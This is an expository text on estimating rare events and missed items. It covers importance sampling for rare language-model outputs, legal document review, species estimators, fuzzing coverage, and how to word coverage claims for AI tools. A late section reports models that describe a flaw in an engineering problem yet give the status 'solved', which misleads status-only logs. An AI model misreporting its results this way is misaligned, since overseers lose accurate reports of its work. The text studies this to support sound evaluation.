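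Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, only 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake for a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe to release. The straight line is also an assumption about values nobody has observed, as are the fitted curves that predict the results of many attempts from a few.

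Another approach is to look for rare inputs to a deterministic model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes methods for estimating how often a randomly chosen input would make a particular token the model's top choice. One method, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the event happens on one input in a million, and the new distribution makes every triggering input 1,000 times as likely. Ten thousand draws will then include about ten hits. Each hit counts as only 1/1,000, so the estimate is 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

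Importance sampling fails if its search never finds a triggering input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several methods on small models, using events with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest events, even though all of them were possible. An estimate of zero can therefore be as misleading as a count of zero successes.

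Other methods avoid such zeros by working with the numbers inside the model instead of searching for inputs. One splits these numbers into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 real inputs provide a million artificial combinations. It wrongly assumes the two parts are independent, so it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the event's probability in stages. If each of nine stages keeps the top tenth of the internal states from the stage before, the final probability is (1/10)⁹, or 10⁻⁹, although no stage requires estimating a chance smaller than one in ten. The method was more accurate than the recombination method on two of their three models and about equal on the third. But when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the recombination method could score better.

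Both methods depend on an approximate description of the model's internal states. That description may include states that no real input would produce, so a positive estimate doesn't prove that the event is possible. These methods can help a tester judge whether s is closer to 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but they don't prove that s is zero or even guarantee an upper limit on it.

### No procedure works for every program

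Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. It follows that no general tool can read the description of any method and always work out whether the method can ever succeed on a given case.

Suppose a program called Checker could always determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if Checker's output is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicted. Checker is wrong whichever output it gives, so it cannot exist.

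A tool that decided reachability would solve the halting problem. If we add a final instruction to any program to print the correct answer to some case, the new program can succeed on that case only if the original program stops. Deciding whether the case is reachable would therefore also decide whether the original program stops. Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

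Some questions about reachability can be answered despite these results. Anyone can see that a program consisting of an endless loop will never print an answer. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, and nobody knows whether a program that tests these numbers in order and stops at the first exception would ever stop. If there is an exception, the program will eventually find it, but if there isn't, running the program will never prove that.

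Both theorems also assume unlimited time and memory. A method with fixed limits on both has only finitely many possible runs, so a tester could in principle check them all. For a language model with a limit on reply length, the obstacle is therefore the number of possible outputs, not undecidability. Undecidability matters more for open-ended methods, such as a program that searches for a proof until it finds one.

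### Does the proof fit the system?

A proof about a method applies to the method as its author described it. Under the rules of chess, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, but it could end up there if a player's sleeve pushes it or a chess program has a bug. Checking whether the real system matches the description requires observation.

Small numerical differences can break a guarantee. Companies often *quantize* models, storing their numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) found that quantizing a model changed its top search result for 14% to 46% of queries, even when its classification accuracy stayed the same. The original top result is guaranteed to stay on top only if its lead over the second exceeds twice the largest rounding error, because its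 score can fall by that much while the second's rises by as much. An exhaustive check of the original model therefore doesn't carry over to the quantized version unless the leads are large enough. Sato's faster procedure had a smaller effect of the same kind. It added numbers in a different order, which changed fewer than 1% of individual results and left the horizons the same.

A proof that s is zero is therefore only as reliable as its premises. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the running system differs from the one in the proof, she should allow for up to a 1% chance that the case is reachable. More trials may barely reduce that figure if the difference would make s only slightly positive.

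But trials can be very effective against more specific doubts. The records officer's proof that "Scan 41" is unreachable assumes that the index contains none of the file's text. Suppose she worries that a colleague has removed the password and had the file indexed again. If that had happened, a search for almost any word from the text would find the file, so a single failed search would be enough to reassure her.

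## Estimating what a search has missed

The records officer could test her search tool on "Scan 41" because she knew the file existed. A lawyer looking for every document relevant to a case, or an engineer looking for every bug in a program, doesn't have a list of what there is to find. Each missed item is a case on which the search has always failed, but nobody knows which items were missed or how many. The more there are, the lower the search's recall, which is the share of the items sought that it found.

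### Sampling the discarded pile

Law firms often use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. When the reviewers stop, many documents remain unread. Reading a random sample of these gives an estimate of *elusion*, the share of the unread documents that are relevant.

Suppose a review has found 5,000 relevant documents and left 1,000,000 unread. A lawyer reads 3,000 of the unread ones, chosen at random, and none is relevant. By the rule of three, elusion is at most about 0.1% at 95% confidence, so the unread documents may still include up to about 1,000 relevant ones. Recall could be as low as 5,000/6,000, or 83%. If the review had found only 500 relevant documents, recall could be as low as 33% with the same sample result.

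The upper limit holds even for documents the software would never have put near the front of the queue. The lawyer picks her sample without using the software, so these documents are as likely to be in it as any others in the pile.

*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, a 2021 paper, describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, the number needed to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. Two percent of a million documents is 20,000, four times as many as the review in the example found. If a sample of 2,399 contains no relevant documents, the margin is smaller, but the review could still have missed 1,250 relevant documents, which would make its recall 80%.

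*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) argues that samples of 385 or 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. One reason is that only the relevant documents in a sample can be used to estimate recall. If 0.6% of a collection is relevant, a random sample of 2,400 documents from the whole collection will contain about 14 relevant ones, and the estimate depends on how many of those 14 the review found.

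The sample also provides no information about documents that never reached the pile. In Grossman and Cormack's example, a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of what the software finds. Overall recall is therefore 42%. A lawyer who samples only the software's discards will miss the losses at the other two stages.

She also has to recognise a relevant document when she reads one. Experts often disagree about relevance. If one expert judged a whole collection and another graded the result, Grossman and Cormack would expect a recall of only about 65%. If the lawyer recognises 65% of the relevant documents in her sample, the limit of 1,000 missed documents rises to about 1,540. Knowing how the software classified each document can make her judgement worse. Grossman and Cormack compare readers who know this to Clever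 Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from questioners who knew the answers. If her viewer shows a scanned letter as a blank page, she will mark it irrelevant however many documents she samples.

### Deciding when to stop

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, use similar software to screen articles and also need a rule for when to stop. Under a common rule called "accept on zero", the team samples the unread articles and stops if none in the sample are relevant. Otherwise, it resumes the review and tests again later.

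Repeating the test makes it unreliable. If the pile holds 1,000 relevant documents in a million, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing none, which would let the pile pass. If the team tests ten times and the number of relevant documents hardly falls between tests, the pile has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that the same problem affects teams that draw one sample at the start and stop as soon as their estimated recall reaches the target. Suppose every document in a large collection is relevant, the target is 50%, and the team stops when it has reached five of ten sampled documents. Its recall at that point averages about 45%.

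Their solution is to set a stricter target before the review begins. Separate staff first read a random sample that contains a set number of relevant documents. The main reviewers then work through the collection in any order until they have come across enough of those documents. The table gives the numbers needed for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the reviewers must find | Share |
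|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

In the first row, the review can stop too early only if all 14 sampled documents are among the first 80% of relevant documents that the reviewers find. The chance of this is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%.

Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of nine topics in a collection of about 160,000 documents, with 100 random samples of each size. For the topic whose recall they plot, only a few simulated reviews stopped below 80% recall. The main drawback of small samples was the extra work they could create. With 14 relevant documents in the sample, one review of that topic continued until the 759th of 805 batches because the last sampled document was hard to find. For another topic, the longest review with a sample of 14 took 14 times as much work as the longest with a sample of 30.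 Larger samples do not always reduce the total work, though, because finding relevant documents for the sample also takes work. For the rarest topic, staff had to read about 410 irrelevant documents to find each relevant one.

The guarantee assumes that the staff judged the sample correctly. With a sample of 14, a single irrelevant document marked as relevant could keep the reviewers working almost to the end of the collection.

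Lewis and colleagues also examined a stopping rule that Shemilt and colleagues considered for systematic reviews. Under this rule, the review team estimates the number of relevant articles from an initial sample and stops after finding that many. If 10 of 1,000 sampled articles are relevant, a collection of 50,000 should contain about 500, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 240 to 920. If the true number is 400, the team will screen the entire collection looking for another 100 articles that do not exist. If it is 900, the team will stop at 500, with a recall of 56%.

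### Two independent searchers

A second search can also help estimate what the first one missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 relevant documents and another, working independently, finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40, or 60%. If her 30 are also 60% of all the relevant documents, there are 50 in total. Together the reviewers found 46, so they missed about four.

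Ecologists call this method *capture–recapture*, because they use it to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The general formula is

estimated total = (number found by the first × number found by the second) / number found by both.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 20 documents in common instead of 24, the estimated total would be 60, and the number missed would rise from four to ten.

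Items that neither reviewer could ever find do not affect the estimate. If there are also 20 relevant voicemails that neither reviewer can search, the counts are still 40, 30 and 24, and the estimated total is still 50.

The estimate is also too low if both reviewers struggle with the same items. Suppose there are 50 relevant emails and 50 relevant handwritten notes, and each reviewer finds 80% of the emails and 10% of the notes. Each will find about 45 items, with 32 or 33 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 62. Together they will seem to have missed about five items but will have missed about 42. Working separately does not prevent this, because the same items are hard for both reviewers to find. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same explanation for why separately written programs fail together.

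The estimate is too high when the reviewers have opposite strengths. If one reviewer finds 80% of the emails and 20% of the notes, and the other does the reverse, they will have about 16 items in common, and the formula will give a total of about 156. The firm cannot tell from the lists alone which kind of error is present. It can reduce both kinds by estimating emails and notes separately, but only if it knows that the difference matters and each reviewer finds enough emails and enough notes.

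### The chance that the next observation is new

A single search sometimes finds the same thing more than once. In *Estimating the Number of Classes*, Mao and Lindsay (2007) analyse a study in which researchers read 2,586 randomly chosen fragments of active genes. The fragments came from 1,825 different genes, of which 1,434 appeared only once and 253 appeared twice.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. Here that is 1,434 of the 2,586 fragments, or 55%. The estimate works because, if the fragments were shuffled, the last one would be from a gene that had not appeared before exactly when that gene appears once in the whole sample, which has a 55% chance. One more fragment from the same source should have almost the same chance of being from a new gene.

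The result does not show how many genes remain. Suppose genes seen only once make up 2% of 1,000 observations. The next observation then has about a 2% chance of revealing a new gene. There could be 20 unseen genes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, or 20 million, each with a one-in-a-billion chance.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates both questions from a third, which is how many new kinds a further search of a given length will find. The naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R.A. Fisher this in the 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya. For a second search as long as the first, the standard estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. For the gene data, this formula predicts that another 2,586 fragments would reveal about 1,223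 new genes.

The formula becomes too erratic to use when the second search is much longer than the first. Other methods can handle longer second searches, but without extra assumptions, the maximum ratio of the second search's length to the first's grows only with the logarithm of the first's length. To predict further, researchers have to assume something about the rarest kinds, such as that their frequencies follow a power law.

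### Why unseen kinds have only a lower limit

The statistician Anne Chao derived a widely used estimate of the smallest number of unseen kinds:

(number of kinds seen once)² / (2 × number of kinds seen twice).

For the gene data this gives 1,434²/506, or about 4,060 unseen genes. The formula is most accurate when all kinds are equally common. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (Daley and Smith, 2016) compares a population of about 2,718 equally common kinds with one of 4,000 kinds whose frequencies vary in a particular way. A suitably sized sample from either population should contain about 1,000 kinds once and 500 twice, so Chao's formula gives 1,000 unseen kinds for both. This is right for the first population, but the second has 2,000 unseen kinds.

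The third count differs between these two populations, so a formula that uses more counts can raise the lower limit. But Daley and Smith point out that a finite set of counts can never rule out infinitely many kinds.

Mao and Lindsay prove a similar result for confidence limits. Suppose the source of the gene fragments also contained another million genes, which together account for one fragment in 100,000. A sample of 2,586 fragments would include none of them about 97% of the time. A statistician who usually reports an upper limit of 20,000 genes without the extra million would therefore report the same limit almost as often with them, and it would be wrong. Her 95% limit can be valid for every possible population only if it is nearly always infinite. More precisely, they prove that a valid 95% upper limit on the odds that a kind goes undetected must be infinite at least 95% of the time.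 Their result for the number of kinds is slightly weaker.

Valid lower limits exist because a population with very few unseen genes would be unlikely to produce so many genes seen only once. Mao and Lindsay's most cautious 95% lower limit implies about 2,570 unseen genes. They expect capture–recapture estimates of population size to allow only lower limits too, though they only sketch how to prove it.

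The lawyer sampling the discarded pile could put an upper limit on the number missed because the pile held a known number of documents and each was equally likely to be in her sample. There is no list of the genes to sample from, and a rare gene is hard to detect for the same reason the first sample missed it.

A lower limit on what a search has missed implies an upper limit on recall, but deciding to stop requires a lower limit on recall. Such estimates can still work in practice. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) combines Chao's estimator with a new way of choosing documents for review. One rule stops when the central estimate of recall reaches the target, and a more cautious one uses the 95% confidence interval. In simulations, one version of the cautious rule achieved about the same recall as earlier methods with less reading. These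 simulations are good evidence for similar collections, but they don't guarantee the same recall for a collection with an unusual group of hard documents.

### Planted items

A manager can test a search by planting documents in the collection and counting how many the searchers find. If they find 18 of 20, she can be 95% confident that they would find at least about 72% of documents like those. If they also find 450 real documents, she might estimate that there are 500 in all, but only if she assumes that real documents are as easy to find as planted ones. If all the planted documents were typed memos, the test would provide no evidence about how well the searchers find handwritten notes.

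The sampled documents in Lewis and colleagues' stopping rule serve the same purpose without this assumption. They are real relevant documents chosen at random, so hard ones appear in the sample about as often as in the collection. Finding the sampled documents requires much more reading than writing 20 memos does.

Software engineers plant faults by making small changes to a program. They call the altered programs *mutants* and count how many their tests detect. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) notes that between 10% and 40% of mutants may behave exactly like the original program, so no test could detect them. For example, a change to code that only stores results to avoid recomputing them may leave every output the same.

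These undetectable mutants make the score hard to interpret. Suppose the tests detect 540 of 1,000 mutants. If 10% are undetectable, the tests have found 60% of the detectable ones, but if 40% are undetectable, they have found 90%. To find out which, engineers would have to show that particular mutants are undetectable, and repeated testing cannot do that. The problem matters less when they compare two sets of tests on the same mutants, because the undetectable ones count equally against both sets.

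### What a fuzzer has not reached

*Fuzzing* tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme proposed treating this as a search for species, in which each input is an observation and each piece of code it runs is a species. The number of pieces that only one input has reached helps to estimate what the search has missed.

One use is to estimate *residual risk*, the chance that the next input will reveal a bug when none has so far. After 100 million inputs without a crash, the rule of three puts the chance of a crash on each input at no more than three in 100 million, if that chance stays constant. With most modern fuzzers it doesn't, because they keep inputs that reach new code and build on them, so their chance of reaching a given piece of code tends to rise. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in 2021 that the resulting bias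 shrinks as testing continues.

Even a correct estimate applies only to inputs from that fuzzer, and an attacker may use an input that the fuzzer could never generate. Testers therefore also want to know the fuzzer's *reachable coverage*, the amount of code it could ever reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, first looked for this limit directly in week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which used more than a century of processor time. Coverage showed signs of levelling off for only one program when they plotted time on a logarithmic scale.

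They then tested seven estimators, including Chao's and two *jackknife* estimators. The simplest jackknife estimates the total by adding the number of pieces of code reached so far to the number that exactly one input has reached. On five programs of fewer than 600 lines each, where the fuzzer reached everything it could within a million inputs, the estimates eventually became accurate. After an early period, all but one of the estimators were within 15% of the true value on average, and the jackknives did best.

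Larger programs were much harder. The table shows averages over 30 runs per program, measured in *basic blocks*, which are short stretches of code that always run from start to finish.

| Program | Blocks reached in one day | Range of the seven estimates after one day | Blocks reached in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
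| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

On five of the six programs, the fuzzer reached more code within a week than any of the estimators had predicted it ever could. Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after the ridges that climbers mistake for a summit. After one day on gif2png, all seven estimates implied that nothing was left to find, but the fuzzer later reached 20 more blocks.

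The fuzzers' changing behaviour does not fully explain the errors. Liyanage and colleagues also ran simulations in which each block kept a fixed chance of being reached and the true total was known. The estimators still produced false peaks early on, and they became accurate to within about 3% only after roughly a tenth of the time needed to reach everything. If reaching everything took 30 days, the best estimates would be good after about three, but a tester who doesn't know the full length cannot tell whether three days is enough.

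Analyzing the program's code could in principle provide the missing upper limit by showing which parts no input can reach. In practice, the tools sometimes count too little code as reachable and sometimes too much. Google's open-source fuzzing service uses such a tool to list the functions a fuzzer can reach. In most of the 138 projects that Liyanage and colleagues examined, the fuzzer had already reached more functions than the tool listed. A more precise tool counted 228 reachable blocks in one of the small programs, but the fuzzer never reached more than 104.

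Later work has not solved the problem. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) fitted six mathematical distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution gave estimates no more accurate than those of existing methods. They say these methods often estimate too high, whereas the 2023 study found that they estimated too low on large programs, so a tester cannot simply correct for a known bias.

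Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose two groups of experiments that may show when the estimates are reliable. The first would generate large artificial programs with known unreachable parts and compare the estimates with the truth. The second would use real programs and group the same data into 15-minute and 60-minute periods. A reliable estimator should give similar answers for both groupings, although similar answers could still be wrong.

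The other plan, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), concerns a proposed rule that an estimate can be trusted when the number of pieces of code seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. If every piece is equally easy to reach, the number still unseen at that point is no larger than the number seen once. But in real code some pieces are much harder to reach than others, so a program could meet the condition while thousands of very rarely reached pieces remained unseen. The researchers plan to check whether such programs are uncommon enough for the rule to be useful.

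## Claims of verified coverage for AI-assisted analysis

A law firm might tell a client that its AI tool has reviewed 40,000 contracts with "verified full coverage". *Coverage* is the share of a stated set of cases that a method has handled correctly, or that someone claims it can handle. The firm could mean that the software opened every file, that it passed a test, or that it could not miss any problem in the contracts. Lawyers can check the first two claims by counting files and reading the test results, but no test could establish the third.

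### Five kinds of claim

Claims about the coverage of AI-assisted review, screening, auditing and research are mostly of five kinds.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can a finite test supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The method processed every item | A log entry for each item, compared with a separate list of the items | Yes, by counting |
| It handled the tested items correctly | A reliable check of each result | Yes |
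| Its recall is at least r on a stated population | A random sample of the items it should find in that population | Yes, at a stated level of confidence |
| Nothing in the subject is beyond it | At least one success on every case, or a proof | Only if the subject is a finite list of cases |
| A named part of the subject is beyond it | A proof, or other knowledge of how the method works | No, although one success can refute the claim |

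Software can record evidence that it processed every item. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool for screening titles and abstracts in systematic reviews. The tool sends each record to a language model and stores the full response, along with the model's name, its settings, the prompt version and the time. Anyone can compare the stored responses with the list of records to check that none was skipped. The responses don't show whether the model was right, and they don't cover articles missing from the list.

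If the firm lists 30 types of clause, one success on each shows that the tool can find at least one example of each type. The tool may still miss other examples of those types, or types that aren't on the list.

### A tool that finds 500 out of 500

Suppose the firm wants to know how well its tool finds change-of-control clauses, which let the other party end a contract if the company gets a new owner. Lawyers draw 500 contracts at random from those that contain such a clause, and the tool finds the clause in all of them. By the rule of three, the firm can be 95% confident that the tool misses the clause in at most about 0.6% of the contracts that have one. If 10,000 of the 40,000 contracts have the clause, the tool could still miss up to about 60 of them.

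The limit applies only to the population that the lawyers sampled. If they searched for the phrase "change of control" and sampled from the results, the limit covers only contracts that use that phrase. They could avoid this by reading randomly chosen contracts in full, but if a quarter of the contracts have the clause, they would have to read about 2,000 to find 500.

The 500 successes don't show whether the tool can find types of clause that were absent from the sample, such as an unusual penalty clause. The sample may also leave out rare forms of the clause that was tested. If one in a thousand of these clauses is in a handwritten amendment, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of including none of them. The tool could miss every handwritten clause without exceeding the 0.6% limit.

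The lawyers also need to try the tool on contracts without the clause, because a tool that flagged every contract would also find 500 out of 500.

### A tool that fails on 60 different cases

Suppose the firm next gives the tool 60 randomly chosen handwritten amendments to interpret, with one attempt at each, and the tool fails on all of them. At 95% confidence, its average success probability on such amendments is at most about 4.9%.

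Individual amendments may be much easier than that. If the tool always succeeded on 4% of amendments and never on the rest, a random sample of 60 would include none of that 4% about 9% of the time. Even two of the 60 amendments the firm tested could have an s of 0.75, because the tool would fail on both about 6% of the time.

Sixty failures on one amendment would put the same 4.9% limit on s for that amendment, but they would provide no evidence about any other. The firm needs to test many amendments to learn about the whole group, and to repeat the test many times on any amendment it wants to assess individually.

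### Replacing an overclaim

The firm could replace each of the following overclaims with a statement that its evidence supports.

| Overclaim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| The AI reviewed everything. | The tool returned a response for each of the 40,000 files on the client's list. In 312 of them it found no readable text. |
| Lawyers have verified the AI's accuracy. | The tool found the change-of-control clause in all 500 contracts where lawyers had marked one. |
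| The AI finds every change-of-control clause. | At 95% confidence, the tool misses the clause in at most 0.6% of this client's contracts that have one. |
| No legal issue is beyond the AI. | The tool found at least one example of each of the 30 issues on our checklist. We did not test it on other issues. |
| The AI can't interpret handwritten amendments. | The tool failed on 60 randomly chosen amendments, tried once each. At 95% confidence, its average success on such amendments is at most 4.9%. |

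Each statement should also give the model's version, the prompt and the date of the test. Some researchers already limit their claims to the cases they tested. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports that its models could achieve perfect sensitivity (the medical term for recall), "at least for the reviews under examination".

### Why a second model is a weak check

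Checking the tool's work by hand is expensive, so the firm may use a second model to check it. If each model misses 5% of clauses and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 0.25% of clauses. But if the second model misses half of the clauses the first one missed, that overlap rises to 2.5%.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger group of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

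Models from the same company had more similar errors, so choosing a second model from a rival company should help a little. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for which company made them. A firm that picks the two most accurate models may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expected.

These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose, but not how often both are wrong on the same item, which matters more when the only answers are "relevant" and "not relevant". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers may have leaked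 into the training data made almost no difference.

Adding many more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

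Shared misses cause the most trouble when people check only the items on which models give different or low-confidence answers. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a systematic review, used two models to screen articles and sent low-confidence cases to a human reviewer. It acknowledges that both models could reject the same relevant study with high confidence, without triggering a human check. The reviewers also checked a random subset of records by hand. Random checks can catch shared misses because they don't depend on either model's output, but the subset has to be large enough to include some.

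### When a model is the grader

A grader that makes the same mistakes as the method it grades will accept some of them as correct. Kim and colleagues measured this by scoring models against another model's answers instead of the true ones. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or with the same design. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

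Suppose a judge answers 90% of questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 80% correctly and fails every question the judge fails. If the two give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions the judge fails, the judge will score the weaker model at 86%.

A model's mistakes can also enter the answer key of a test. *SciLitBench* (2026) describes a collection of articles for testing AI screening. Researchers labelled 200 full papers by hand and found 172 relevant. They then chose a model configuration with perfect recall on this sample, ran it on the remaining papers and checked by hand the ones it accepted. This added 728 relevant papers. If the model wrongly rejected any others, they are probably labelled irrelevant in the key, and a screening tool that also rejects them will not get a lower score.

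The model probably missed few relevant papers. It found all 172 relevant papers it was tested on. If that test had been fair, the model's miss rate would be at most 1.7%, or about 13 papers missed alongside the 728 found. The true limit is somewhat higher, because the researchers chose the configuration for its perfect score on those same papers. They also relabelled 50 papers 8 to 12 weeks later and got the same labels every time. This suggests they would change at most about 6% of their labels, but it would not reveal a mistake they made both times.

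Even so, a test that relies on this key cannot confirm that a tool finds papers the labelling model cannot recognise. To check that, people would need to read a random sample of the papers the model rejected.

### Success reported on impossible problems

A log that marks every task as complete may include tasks that nobody could complete. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had a value or an assumption changed so that the situation could not exist. Every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn that a problem might be faulty.

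In one family of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. In the example that Yang and Wang illustrate, the loads make the beam's left end rise by 3.49 mm, but the faulty version includes a gauge reading that puts it 2.84 mm lower. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, calculated the answer without the gauge reading and reported the problem as solved.

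Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the faulty problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model described the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still gave the status "solved". A program that read only the status would record a success and miss the warning that an engineer would see in the full reply. AI raters classified these replies, and Yang and Wang also checked that the numbers fitted a corrected problem.

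Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 faulty problems, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Sonnet 5 rejected three. When Yang and Wang replaced the form's "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30, up from nine in a run over the same period with the original form. It also solved fewer of the valid problems, 19 instead of 24.

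Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tested six smaller models on 1,102 mathematics problems that lacked essential information or contradicted themselves. With an ordinary prompt, the two best models recognised about a quarter of them as unsolvable. When given permission to call a problem unsolvable, every model recognised a much larger share, but some also rejected more solvable problems. Another language model judged what each reply concluded, and the researchers compared its judgements with human ones on 100 samples.

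A model's report that it cannot do something is also weak evidence. In Yang and Wang's test, gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the faulty problems but also 14 of the 30 valid ones, each time because the calculation was hard to do by hand. An auditor who accepted those reports would have listed solvable problems as impossible.

### Updates and unfamiliar cases

Providers can change a model without changing its name, so an earlier test may no longer apply. Yang and Wang ran Opus 5 three times on the 30 faulty problems, and it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them. In another run that began about a day after the first collection, it rejected only 12, although the prompts and the model's reported name were the same. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its results varied more than the first three runs suggested.

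Opus 5 solved 28 valid problems in the fresh run, compared with 29 before. A company that repeated only an ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the drop in rejections.

Users can also change a method's performance by rewording its prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tried 515 prompts on four published reviews, in 12,360 runs. Recall averaged 83.6%, with a spread of 17 percentage points either way. Someone who rewords a prompt should therefore expect to test the method again. The law firm could reuse its 500 labelled contracts for this, so a new test would need little extra reading. But if developers had used those contracts to improve the tool, success on them would no longer be good evidence of how it performs on the other contracts.

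A method may also be used on cases that differ from those it was tested on. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) measured how well one system screened titles and abstracts for reviews of seven pathogens. Its recall was 72% overall but ranged from 64% for Marburg virus to 77% for Zika. A team that tested the system only on Zika would have overestimated its recall for Marburg.

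Sometimes a test leaves out cases that users will meet. *SESR-Eval* (2025), a test set for screening by title and abstract, excludes 5,418 records that had no abstract, 13.6% of the total. This makes sense for measuring how well models read abstracts, but a real review must also screen the records without them. Suppose a tool finds 97% of the relevant articles that have abstracts and none of those that don't. If relevant articles lack abstracts as often as others do, the tool's recall across all relevant articles is about 84%.

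### AI screening for systematic reviews

One of the strongest published claims for AI screening is about otto-SR, a system for screening articles and extracting their data. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) introduced the system, and the project's promotional page advertises "superhuman performance" and 12 work-years of research in two days.

According to a fuller abstract of the study, otto-SR screened 32,357 citations from five reviews and found 96.7% of the relevant articles, while graduate-level researchers found 81.7%. This is good evidence that otto-SR did better than those researchers on those reviews, but five reviews are too few to show how much recall varies by subject. The tests used the original reviewers' decisions as the answer key, so missing an article that those reviewers had also missed did not lower otto-SR's score.

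In another phase, otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews in medicine. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original reviews, but the original authors would have missed any older ones. Two people checked every discrepancy, so the final results came from otto-SR and its human reviewers together.

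According to the abstract, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an upper quartile of 0.25. With 12 reviews and the quartile formula that most software uses, these figures imply that nine reviews lost no studies and three lost at least one each. The median doesn't show how many studies those three lost or how important those studies were.

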